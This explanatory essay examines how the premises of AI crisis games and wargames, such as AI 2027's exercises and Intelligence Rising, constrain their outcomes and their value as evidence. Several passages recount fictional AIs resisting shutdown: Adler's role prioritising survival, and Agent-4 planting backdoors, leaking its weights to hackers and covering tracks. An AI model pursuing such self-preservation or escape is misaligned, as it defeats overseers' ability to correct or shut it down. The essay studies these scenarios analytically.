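# How built-in premises shape the outcomes of AI crisis games

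## What is an AI crisis game, and what is decided before anyone plays?

An AI crisis game is an exercise in which people take assigned roles and make decisions in a simulated crisis over advanced AI. Most players represent governments or AI companies, and in some games one player represents the AI itself. The format descends from the wargames that Prussian officers used from the late 18th century to teach strategy, and more directly from the political-military games that the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, ran in the 1950s and 1960s to study confrontations between nuclear powers. Organizers use AI crisis games to train people who may one day face such decisions and to explore how events might unfold. Exploration is much harder to judge than training, because someone has to describe the future before play begins, and whatever the players discover depends on that description.

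### From briefing to ruling

Play usually runs in rounds. Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017, has a well-documented procedure that starts with a briefing. In a set of slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the organizers ask each person to act as the United States, China, Tencent or Alphabet might. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version for eight players, in teams of two, who also received sheets about their organization and their character.

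The teams then negotiate, and each commits to its moves without seeing what the others chose. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that a team's turn has two parts. It may take two "policy actions", which can be almost anything a government or company could attempt, from a tariff to sabotage, and it divides its research effort among AI projects. The team can keep either part secret.

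Next the facilitator, the person running the game, resolves all the moves at once. In the 2020 version, dice determined the results of research projects, with one die for each unit of scarce AI "talent" that a team had committed. For policy actions, the facilitator judges what happened by weighing the actions against scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, then tells the players, privately if a move was secret. The next round starts from the world the facilitator has just described.

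That description can be sweeping. At the end of one early game in Cambridge, three people were playing the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In the update for 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, and most people were content because of a universal basic income. China was preparing a small city on Mars. Somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. The facilitator had determined both the technological progress and the effects of the players' actions. Players can record disagreements with such rulings in the debrief after each game.

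### Three families of game

The AI Futures Project, the group that published the AI 2027 forecast, gathers about a dozen people for game sessions of five hours or more. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in one session and wrote about it in 2025. Other players took the roles of US President and Chief of Staff, and one person represented the entire AI safety community. A member of the project facilitated. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the forecast's pace. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values, which made his character not evil but willing to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The players then pursued their characters' goals, and the session could end in ways that the published forecast did not describe.

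Intelligence Rising covers longer periods. Its early games typically ran for four to eight turns of one or two years each, starting between 2020 and 2028. In the structured versions, research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which AI abilities a team must reach before attempting others. When the designers moved the game online during the pandemic, they reduced the tree to two lanes, one for language and world-modeling and one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They also wrote down the conditions under which a team wins or everyone loses. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, most often with eight to 12 players, for clients that included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. The designers regard the game mainly as a teaching tool, but also consider it useful for exploring plausible futures.

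RAND's Day After AGI exercises are much shorter. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for ten to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In the reported runs, they played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US President in a security crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The researchers write the crisis in advance and present it in two turns. In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times with different people, participants face a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND compiles what participants needed to know, what capabilities they wished they had and which response plans they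 thought should already exist.

### What the designers fix

A premise is anything about the simulated world that the designers fix before play, including the rules that determine what happens. Eight kinds account for most of the influence premises have on a game's outcome.

| Premise | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When AI of a given capability exists | Superhuman AI by the end of 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
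| Takeoff speed | How quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it | Progress at the AI 2027 forecast's pace, a few months to a round (AI Futures Project) |
| Order of abilities | What AI learns to do first | The technology tree (Intelligence Rising) |
| Likelihood of misalignment | The chance that an AI's goals differ from those its developers intended | A dice roll for the AI's starting values (AI Futures Project) |
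| Starting balance of power | Who begins with money, talent and force | Scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power (Intelligence Rising) |
| Dispositions in the roles | What each character wants | The AI's instruction to put self-preservation first (Adler's session) |
| Adjudication rules | How an attempt becomes a result | One die for each unit of talent (Intelligence Rising, 2020) |
| Stopping point | When play ends, and so which consequences players see | After the second turn, about a week into the crisis (RAND) |

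The designers are often candid about these choices. Avin and colleagues called their "sped-up timeline" a limitation and an assumption that is "in no way certain", and told players so in every debrief. They said they kept it because nobody can realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, role-play works best with large and uncertain effects, and a fast timeline is more dramatic. They added that if AI does transform the world within decades, preparing decision-makers becomes extremely important. These are sound reasons for building a training exercise that way, but they are not evidence that the timeline is correct.

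Some premises are never written down. In the unstructured games that came before the technology tree, rulings depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues called the facilitator's "world model", a general sense of how AI and politics work. The facilitators tried to keep it sound by following the research. But if a player's gamble failed because the facilitator thought it technically hopeless, the facilitator's belief had shaped the outcome just as a printed rule would.

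### How an outcome comes about

A simple model helps to keep the parts distinct:

outcome = f(premises, player choices, rulings, chance)

Player choices are what people decide to do in their roles. Rulings are the facilitator's decisions wherever the rules leave room, and chance is the dice or random number generator. Premises also govern these other three factors, because they determine which moves are open to the players, how much discretion the facilitator has and how many faces of a die mean disaster. Suppose two governments sign a treaty to slow AI development and one of them cheats. The treaty's survival depends on trust between the players, but also on whether the facilitator rules that inspectors notice the cheating. That ruling rests on a premise about how easily a country can hide a large data center.

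Repeating a game with the same premises and new players does less to settle such matters than one might expect, because only choices, rulings and chance vary from run to run. If nine groups out of ten reach the same outcome, people in those positions may reliably make the same decisions, or the premises may have allowed them no other outcome. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

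### Levine's objection and Schelling's reply

This difficulty is older than AI. In 1964 three RAND researchers, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, argued over the worth of crisis games in a series of drafts. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that they circulated the drafts through RAND's internal mail. RAND published the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones). Levine knew the method at first hand, since a RAND memorandum on its crisis games lists him among the colleagues who had taken part.

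Levine feared that people who spent hours playing a plausible scenario would come to see it as probable, while scenarios they had not played stayed abstract. He complained of "ersatz history", meaning invented events that strayed far from the present, and "ersatz people", meaning players who differed from the leaders they represented. He also expected readers to treat results as evidence even when they were not, especially when a report used the language of policy conclusions. There has since been some support for this last concern. According to PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's public education site, senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they once played, and vivid results can persuade them more than laboratory findings do.

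When applied to AI games, the objection is that the reasoning is circular, because people treat a game's result as evidence for a premise that the designers built into it. In its strongest form, the objection describes a group that expects AI to advance quickly and be hard to control, and designs a scenario in which both happen. The group recruits players who mostly share its concern and appoints one of its own members to rule on disputed events. The game ends in disaster and leaves the participants shaken. The group then reports that knowledgeable people, playing freely, could not prevent the disaster. Forty more runs would make the report more impressive but would not strengthen its evidence, because each would start from the same assumptions. Lincoln Bloomfield, who organized political exercises for senior officials at MIT, conceded the central point in 1984, writing that in such games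 "the controlling prediction has already been made" by whoever designs the situation.

No published game fits that caricature exactly, but some resemble it in part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that all five of their conference games took place at gatherings of the Effective Altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common, and that at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of the field. The three facilitators had designed the game and written the paper, and they acknowledge "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit the players' expertise with making the games more realistic, and Bloomfield thought that games with inexperienced players had little value for policy. But the people who know most about advanced AI are also the most likely to start with the same expectations as the designers.

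Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, defended games for producing interactions that a lone analyst cannot, rather than for predicting events. He reserved the word "game" for exercises with at least two separate centers of decision, neither of which knows the other's plans or has all of its information. This arrangement produces bargaining, threats, misread signals and doubt about what the other side has already done. An analyst working alone cannot misunderstand their own plan in the way an opponent would. Schelling compared the designer to someone who draws a picture with a face hidden in it and can learn how hard the face is to find only by showing the picture to somebody else. He made the same case in *The Role of War Games and Exercises* (1987), writing that however rigorous the analysis, a person cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

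The reply refutes the claim that games return only what designers put in, because players can find or miss a move that the designers would never have predicted. It doesn't justify the premises, though, because a surprise in an invented world is still about how people behave in that world. The reply also applies better to some AI games than to others. Intelligence Rising, with rival teams and concealed moves, is a game in Schelling's sense. The RAND exercise seats a single government committee at one table and scripts the adversary, so whatever people learn from it must come from the participants' knowledge and discussion rather than from a clash between two sides that cannot see each other's plans.

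### Claims with an "if" and claims without

Levine and Schelling can both be right, provided that readers keep two kinds of claim apart. A conditional claim has the form "if these premises hold, this tends to happen". An unconditional claim drops the first half and says that this will probably happen. Elementary probability shows how much the missing half matters:

P(outcome) = P(outcome | premises) × P(premises) + P(outcome | other premises) × P(other premises)

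At best, a game helps estimate the first term on the right, the chance of the outcome given the game's premises. In an invented example, eight in ten groups reach an international agreement in a game that assumes superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, within two years. A reader takes 80% as the chance of agreement under that assumption and gives the assumption itself a 20% chance of being true. The game then accounts for 16 percentage points of the overall probability of agreement. It doesn't cover the 80% chance that the assumption is false, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Even that range depends on the players having behaved as real leaders would.

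Conditional claims can still be useful. A government may want a plan for an attack by uncontrolled AI without thinking one likely, just as it plans for earthquakes, and Smith and colleagues justify the RAND series largely in those terms. But public accounts can easily omit the condition. Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), listed among the key conclusions from Intelligence Rising that misinformation, bias and many other problems will emerge well before highly powerful AI does. That may well be true, but the game provides little support for it because the designers had written "concerns", harmful consequences of AI applications, into the rules for players to deal with.

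The same example shows that adding the "if" back is not always enough. "If AI applications have harmful consequences, players will meet harmful consequences" is true but uninformative, because it only repeats its premise. A conditional finding is interesting when someone who had read all the premises could not have worked it out before play.

### Why AI games are more exposed than military ones

Jones, the third party to the RAND exchange, answered the complaint about invented history by suggesting that designers could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He argued that rivalries such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably persist for a few years, so a game set in the near future need not stray far from fact. An AI crisis game can also borrow today's rivalries, but it cannot treat the AI as a minor addition, because people disagree about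 when a certain kind of AI will exist, what it will be able to do and whether anyone will control it. Smith and colleagues note that experts have not even settled on a definition of AGI.

The designer of a naval game can take the odds that a missile hits a ship from test firings and past battles. Those odds may be wrong, but they can be checked. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that every way of gaining knowledge needs rules for telling error from truth. Researchers on Cold War crises could at least look for such a check, because they had the Korean War, Berlin and Cuba to study. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, compared the decisions and the escalation of violence in RAND's games with those in real crises. By contrast, no government has yet had to manage a superintelligent system, or a large-scale loss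 of control in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI.

Nuclear war between two armed superpowers had no precedent either, and early games about it yielded opposite lessons within one institution. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both used games to study nuclear conflict in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The games and the people both differed, so the contrast cannot show how much was due to the games' design.

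Even so, the designers of nuclear games had an advantage over the designers of AI games. They knew roughly what the weapons did and were mainly unsure how leaders would behave, and human players can stand in tolerably well for leaders. In an AI game, much of the uncertainty is about how the AI itself will behave, and a human player is a poor substitute for it. Adler, who played the AI, remarked that a real superintelligence would probably have come up with better plans than any of his.

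The opening years of games that began in 2020 have passed, so designers can compare their early steps up the technology tree with what happened. The rulings that settle endings concern systems more advanced than any that exist, for which the usual forecasting aids are weak. Avin (2024) observes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of methods for thinking about AI's future, that expert predictions about AI tend to fare poorly, partly because forecasters have little to calibrate them against, and that past trends may be only a limited guide to an emerging technology. He also lists dependence on the available expertise and on skilled facilitation among the weaknesses of role-play.

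Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Intelligence Rising's facilitators differed over how to resolve certain events, including how safe an advanced AI system was. The facilitators shared lessons from their games and adjusted the materials as they went, which probably brought their rulings closer together. Closer agreement makes the game more consistent from one session to the next, but it doesn't show that the rulings are right.

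## Can a game built on a published forecast support that forecast?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the exercise that Adler played in, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI overtakes human ability within three years. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. By the end of the year its AI is better than people at everything. The story has two endings, which depend on how OpenBrain handles Agent-4, a system its researchers suspect of working against them. In the "race" ending the company patches the problem superficially, and people eventually lose control. In the "slowdown" ending it shuts Agent-4 down and fixes the underlying fault, and a committee of officials and executives stays in charge.

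AI 2027 was published as a forecast, with predictive accuracy as its stated goal. Its authors later added that 2027 had been the single most likely year in their estimates, while the midpoints fell somewhat later. They have since changed their dates more than once. Many well-informed people have now played the game version, but their play is not an independent test of the forecast, because the forecast and the game have shaped each other from the start.

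### Traffic in both directions

*AI 2027* credits approximately 25 earlier exercises, along with feedback from more than 100 people, with informing its scenario. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives the figure as "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people, and puts the number of runs to date at over 30. The authors say that researching the scenario and running the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussions of advanced AI. The exercises have this effect because a player in the role of President wants to know what the AI can do this month and who else has it, and the facilitator has to answer.

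*AI 2027*'s estimate of when a superhuman coder would arrive relied heavily on measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of how long a coding task AI could complete. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. According to the forecast, if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text in a livelier style, says the supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security make the scenario more than a "cool story". *AI 2027* therefore avoids the crudest form of circularity, which would be to run a game that assumed superhuman AI in 2027 and then cite the game as a reason to expect it.

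The forecast also shapes the game. The AI Futures Project starts its exercise in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. The organizers say they start there because it is the last period in the scenario that feels close to a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then and expect governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. In the session Adler describes, AI abilities then grew at the forecast's pace.

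This is a sensible place to start if the purpose is to study how governments react, but it prevents players from showing that the designers are wrong about the preceding two years. No player can have Congress pass strict licensing in 2026, for example, or have a company secure its weights in time.

Some people were also involved in both the forecast and the game. The project thanks Adler as one of the scenario's reviewers, so he knew the forecast before he played. Other players had tried a game version of the scenario by around the time the scenario was published. This overlap makes the players' reactions less independent of the forecast than the number of names suggests, though it is hardly improper, since few people know the subject well enough to do either job.

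### What an assumption does to the evidence

Let F stand for the part of the forecast that every game takes as given, which is roughly that a superhuman coder exists by April 2027 and that AI then improves at the published pace. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a set of game results on the odds that F is true:

new odds of F = old odds of F × P(results | F is true) / P(results | F is false)

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more likely the results are if F is true than if it is false. Results that are twice as likely if F is true double the odds of F. In a game that assumes F, the facilitator announces a superhuman coder in April 2027 whether or not F is true. The players get the same briefing and make the same kinds of choices in both cases, so the results are equally likely. The ratio is therefore one, and the game leaves the odds of F unchanged.

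A person who gave F a 20% chance before hearing about the games should therefore still give it 20% afterwards, whether eight games ended badly or 80 did. Similarly, a fire drill can usefully show that a building takes nine minutes to empty, but it gives no evidence of how likely a fire is.

A figure of 20% is realistic. In a podcast interview when the scenario came out, Alexander said that he expected things to go more slowly and gave only about a 20% chance that they would go roughly that fast. If 80% of games end badly, the overall chance of a bad ending could be anywhere from 16% to 96%, as in the invented example of the international agreement, depending on what happens in worlds where the forecast is wrong. It is 24% if one in ten of those worlds goes badly and 56% if half do. More games of the same kind would do little to narrow that range. Cutting the share of bad endings in the games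 from 80% to 60% lowers the overall chance by four percentage points, while an equal cut in worlds where the forecast is wrong lowers it by 16.

In the scenario, AI takes about a year to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The AI Futures Project calls this roughly its median guess and considers it plausible that the change could happen up to five times faster or slower, which would take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A game that runs at the published pace therefore leaves out much of what the project itself considers plausible.

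There is one way in which the games can legitimately affect confidence in *AI 2027* as a whole. The scenario continues long after the point where the game begins, and much of what follows concerns human decisions, such as whether a president takes over a company or two governments make a deal. Call those later events B. Then:

P(F and B) = P(F) × P(B | F)

Games can provide evidence about P(B | F), the probability of those decisions given the technical premises. If many good games raised a reader's estimate of P(B | F) from 30% to 50%, the probability of the full story would rise from 6% to 10%. It could never exceed 20%, however many games matched the plot, because the games provide no evidence about P(F), which would stay at 20%.

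The strength of even this more modest inference depends on how independent the games are. Thirty runs that share a briefing, an organizer and a circle of players provide less evidence than 30 independent runs, because whatever misleads one tends to mislead the others. Under a standard statistical correction, n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between the results of different runs. Nobody has measured r for these games, but with an illustrative value of 0.3, 30 runs would carry about as much information as three independent ones.

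Another risk is counting the same games twice as evidence. If writers include a turn in the plot because players kept choosing it, the published plot's resemblance to those games can't also confirm the forecast.

The argument has an exception when participants bring relevant knowledge from their own work. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of them said during a debrief that automated coding was much closer, or much further off, than the game assumed, that remark would be evidence about the forecast. However, the organizers could have obtained the same evidence by asking the researcher, without running a game.

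### "None of this happened in our wargames"

An exchange about the slowdown ending shows how people can use games to argue over a forecast. At this point in the story, a whistleblower has revealed that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The oversight committee locks the shared memory that Agent-4's many copies use to communicate, and eventually shuts the system down. Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker that handles the company's cybersecurity, yet it does almost nothing to save itself.

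In an online discussion, a reader objected that this was hard to believe. One of the scenario's authors replied that the point had come up before and offered several ways the story might still make sense. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but weak at corporate politics. The committee might act before Agent-4 learned of the decision. Trying to escape earlier would also have been very risky for Agent-4.

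The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, and that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be difficult to hide from the system in charge of security. The reader added that Agent-4 could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights in a way that looked like an ordinary break-in, or quietly helped the faction that wanted to press ahead. The author called this the best objection the team had received and accepted that these strategies were plausible, though perhaps not low-risk. But the author also wrote that "none of this happened in our wargames", while allowing that the players might have lacked imagination.

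How much the absence of these moves should count depends on how likely a human player was to think of them if they were good moves. If a player in the AI's seat would think of such a move in 5% of games, the chance of seeing none in 25 games is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28%, so their absence would be unsurprising. Fewer than 25 games are probably relevant, because nobody had a reason to attempt an escape when the AI's goals were benign or the humans never tried to shut it down. If only ten games offered a real opportunity, the chance of seeing no attempt rises to 60%.

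A superintelligence would presumably search for such moves much more thoroughly than a player with half an hour per round. The author's caveat about imagination therefore deserves more weight than the observation it qualifies. The games are weakest as evidence about what a system cleverer than every player would fail to do.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a follow-up scenario in which three American companies are only a month apart and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 expects that the researchers may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers take its weights and covers their tracks. This closely resembles one of the reader's suggestions. In comments published with the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, admitted that the slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls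 over and dies". A reader and a writer, each thinking about the plot, had found a gap that the project's players had missed.

Kokotajlo also drew on what players did in the games. The new scenario fits a great deal of geopolitical upheaval into a few months and ends with a grand treaty. This felt to him a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he took it seriously because things like it happen "quite often" in the exercises. This is a better use of the games than arguing from a move that nobody made, because a treaty depends on how people bargain under pressure, and human players can show something about that.

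There is still a reason to discount a deal reached in the game. Both endings of *AI 2027* include a deal between the United States and China, as Kokotajlo explains in the podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), though he adds that things could very easily go to war instead. Players who have read the scenario already know that it can end with a late deal, so if they make one, their choice partly reflects what they read.

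The follow-up's author noticed a similar resemblance in his own work. He had changed the number of leading companies and the AI's behavior, and was surprised that his ending was still so close to the original's. In both, the rival powers hand enforcement of their treaty to a new AI called Consensus-1, an idea he says he took from *AI 2027*. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He did not know whether the resemblance reflected his lack of imagination or "some genuinely interesting feature of reality". Comparing these scenarios can't settle the question, because each new one takes so much from the last.

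### How playing changes what people believe

Games can also reinforce a forecast through the people who play them. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report large changes in what their players believed, and Adler says his session changed how he thinks about AI risk. The AI Futures Project has invited congressional staffers, journalists and AI researchers. Such people go on to brief politicians, write articles, answer surveys about when powerful AI will arrive and comment on drafts of the next forecast. If a game has changed their estimates, a forecaster who later consults them as experts will get answers that partly reflect the game's premises.

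A game can give players good reason to change their minds. A player might begin with a 20% chance that F is true and a 50% chance of disaster if it is, which makes a 10% chance of disaster by that route. During play, the player sees how quickly a frightened government hands control to a company, and raises the chance of disaster under F to 80%. The combined risk rises to 16% because the player has learned something. But if the player leaves with the same 80% estimate and a combined risk of 32%, their estimate of F must have doubled to 40%, and nothing in the game was evidence for that. In both cases, the player would say yes if asked only whether the game made them more worried. Organizers could tell the cases apart by asking for the two probabilities separately, before and after play.

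Psychologists have good evidence that the unjustified kind of change occurs. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, though neither had received new information about the race.

Explaining an event has a similar effect. In experiments from 1977, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues gave people a patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. Some participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical. Others believed it was real until the experimenters told them that nothing was known about the patient's later life. Explaining the event made both groups judge it more likely. Players do much the same in a debrief when they spend an hour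 working out why their invented crisis went as it did. It is good practice for a facilitator to remind them that the timeline was only an assumption, but the participants who knew from the start that the event was hypothetical were still affected.

How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when they were vague and hard to picture. Superintelligence is normally closer to the hard-to-picture kind. In a crisis game, though, a person across the table plays it, making offers and threats. This is excellent for teaching, but it should also make the prospect seem more probable.

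Expertise doesn't seem to reliably protect people from overestimating how likely a detailed scenario is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. Forecasters who judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break gave higher probabilities than those who judged the break alone. But the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because every case of both is also a case of the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe. Detailed scenarios carry this risk throughout, because each detail that makes the story more convincing also makes it less likely to happen exactly as written.

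These experiments used brief tasks, not four-hour games, and mostly measured opinions straight afterwards, so they cannot show how large the effect on a player is or how long it lasts. One possible remedy is to have people explain a different plausible outcome as well, which Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 made them less attached to the first. Games that end in many different ways may provide some of this protection. According to the AI Futures Project, governments in its exercises sometimes cede power to the leading company, the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, and a few runs escalate to a third world war. A player who hears about all of these has less reason to fix on any one ending. But AI advances quickly in every run, so players never have to imagine an alternative to the forecast's pace.

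Kokotajlo's account of a related activity shows how hard it can be to tell insight from suggestion. He and his colleague Eli Lifland have run sessions in which people spend a couple of hours writing out how they expect the next few decades of AI to go. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he says several participants concluded that their timelines had to be shorter. They had written down the advances they expected soon, then a row of dots, then superintelligence 15 years later, and could not think what would fill the gap.

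This may well be a real discovery, since writing exposed a conflict between two beliefs these people held. They could resolve it by expecting superintelligence sooner, or by deciding that their near-term forecasts were too optimistic or that the advances would help further research less than they had supposed. Kokotajlo mentions only people who came to expect superintelligence sooner. They may have had good reasons, but a slow future is mostly a story of obstacles and delays, which is harder to write in an afternoon than a story in which each advance leads to the next. Based on the experiments on imagination, we would expect the easier story to persuade people more often than it should.

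### Readiness and the search for flaws

None of this makes it foolish to build a game on a forecast. The best defense leaves the probability of F alone. Adler presents the aim as understanding the dynamics of rapid AI development better, and so being able to navigate them, if it does happen. That "if" is enough to justify a good deal of preparation. A precaution is worth taking when:

P(F) × harm avoided if F is true > cost of the precaution

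For a forecast with a 20% chance of coming true, a plan is worthwhile if it would prevent harm worth more than five times its cost. Games are well suited to revealing, for example, that nobody knows which official a company should call when it finds its AI sabotaging research. Choosing that official in advance costs almost nothing, so it would be worthwhile even for someone who gave the forecast a 2% chance.

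The case for drastic measures, such as nationalizing the leading AI companies or striking a rival's data centers, depends heavily on P(F), the probability that the forecast is right, because these measures would do great damage if it were wrong. A vivid exercise doesn't help policymakers estimate that probability, and those who have just finished one are poorly placed to judge it. For these decisions, the estimate has to come from evidence on AI progress.

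A second defense is that acting out a forecast can expose its flaws. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo called the method "scenario scrutiny". He argued that many ambitious plans for AI fail, or at least turn out to have unnoticed problems, once someone games out how they would be implemented and what would follow. He was discussing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario his group wrote to recommend a policy (a companion game has a more cautious US government). He criticized the scenario because nothing important happens in it until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks it would be more realistic for serious domestic regulation to come first and make the deal easier to get. A list of policy recommendations could have hidden that weakness, because it need not include a timeline.

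Scrutiny of this kind can lower confidence in a forecast, which is compatible with the claim that play leaves P(F) unchanged. The game can help someone notice a contradiction between two parts of the forecast, but anyone can confirm the contradiction by rereading the text, regardless of how often the simulated world ended in disaster.

If 30 games turn up no contradiction in a forecast, that is slight evidence for it, and how much depends on how good the games are at finding contradictions. Agent-4's passivity is a discouraging example, since it went uncaught through about 25 exercises and comments from more than 100 reviewers before publication. A consistent story can also be false, since there are consistent stories in which AI progress stalls in 2027 and others in which it takes until 2050.

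Real events can support or undermine the part of the forecast that the game assumes. The authors say they made their predictions concrete partly so that people could later judge who was right, and the game's starting point is now four months away. By the end of April 2027, it should be fairly clear whether any company has an AI that can replace its best engineers, though a successful theft of the AI's weights might stay secret for longer.

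One of the scenario's premises has already shifted in this way. *AI 2027* has a single American company well ahead of its rivals. The essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* questioned whether such a lead would last, given that researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish their results. Someone involved in the wargames replied that the games did not lump the companies together as the scenario did. They added that the race had come to look closer over the previous six months, so they had moved away from this part of the forecast, though they still thought it a reasonable guess. The 2026 follow-up scenario likewise has several companies competing for the lead. Its author attributes the change to the state of the industry at the start of 2026, although players had been acting out competition between separate companies all along.

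## How do the assumed timeline and takeoff speed limit what players can do?

Designers who set the date of superintelligence also limit, often unintentionally, which policies players can carry out. A government can launch a cyberattack or seize a data center within days, but negotiating a treaty, setting up inspections that could detect cheating, or building an advanced chip factory takes much longer. If the game leaves too little time for these slower actions, even wise or cooperative players cannot complete them.

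### Counting the rounds

In an invented example, each round of a game represents three months, and a treaty to slow AI development takes five rounds to negotiate and put into effect. A game that starts nine months before superintelligence gives players three decisions, so no treaty is possible. A game that starts 36 months before gives them twelve, and they can complete a treaty if they begin by round eight. In general:

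decisions available = months until superintelligence / months per round

An action can finish in time only if it needs no more rounds than remain.

The longer game also gives players time to try again if treaty talks collapse. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success. Two attempts fit into twelve rounds, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The same players would never reach a treaty in the nine-month game. Someone who compared the results without considering the games' lengths might attribute the difference to the players' skill or goodwill.

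Nine months is a realistic choice. A game called "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project's exercise, which opens in April 2027, allows about the same amount of time.

Dividing the nine months into shorter rounds would give players more decisions, but the treaty would still take 15 months, six more than the game covers. Intelligence Rising has the opposite problem, with a long calendar but few decisions. Each turn covers two years, so the US team faces a presidential election every second turn. With two policy actions a turn, the team has only four per presidential term. It has plenty of years for a treaty, but proposing one takes a quarter of the term's policy actions.

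Players also have limited real time. In the session Adler described, half an hour of play represented a few months, so players had to compress a long stretch of diplomacy into a short conversation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when a race in Intelligence Rising leads to last-minute negotiations, the two governments usually fail to agree on terms. Even when they hastily draft an agreement, someone often breaks it, and conflict follows in the closing minutes. The facilitators conclude that the best chances come from recognizing the problem early and building trust over years. That is a plausible lesson about diplomacy, but the same pattern would appear if players had just run out of time to negotiate. Organizers could test the two explanations by giving some groups an extra hour for the last turn without changing the simulated dates.

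A short timeline also makes the coercive actions that remain look more attractive, because theft, sabotage and military strikes work quickly, while most forms of cooperation are slow. A nine-month game will therefore tend to contain more coercion than a three-year game, even if the players have the same temperament.

A short timeline also makes other moves much less valuable. In around a third of the most recent Intelligence Rising games, China took over Taiwan's advanced chip factories by force, which set Western companies back by leaving them dependent on factories elsewhere. Such a loss could determine who leads if the game has years to run, but with nine months left, the companies would mostly rely on chips they already had, and no replacement factory could open in time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted in 2024 that their games had assumed that planned factories in Arizona would start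 production in 2026 or 2027, although delays pointed to 2028. A one-year error is half a turn in Intelligence Rising but longer than an entire nine-month game.

Players can sometimes gain time by pausing development. Games of Intelligence Rising often go better when players pause before reaching AGI, though the facilitators consider this perhaps less realistic. If one government leads by a wide margin and can halt its own companies for two rounds, a three-round game becomes a five-round game, which is just long enough for the treaty. If its rivals are close behind and keep going, the pause gains no time. Stopping them may require a treaty, so the players would need the agreement before they had time to negotiate it.

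A designer can also assume that advanced AI speeds up diplomacy, for instance by drafting terms and checking inspection data. This would let a treaty fit into a short game, but the treaty's success would then depend on the designer's guess about how much time the AI saves.

### How much warning players get

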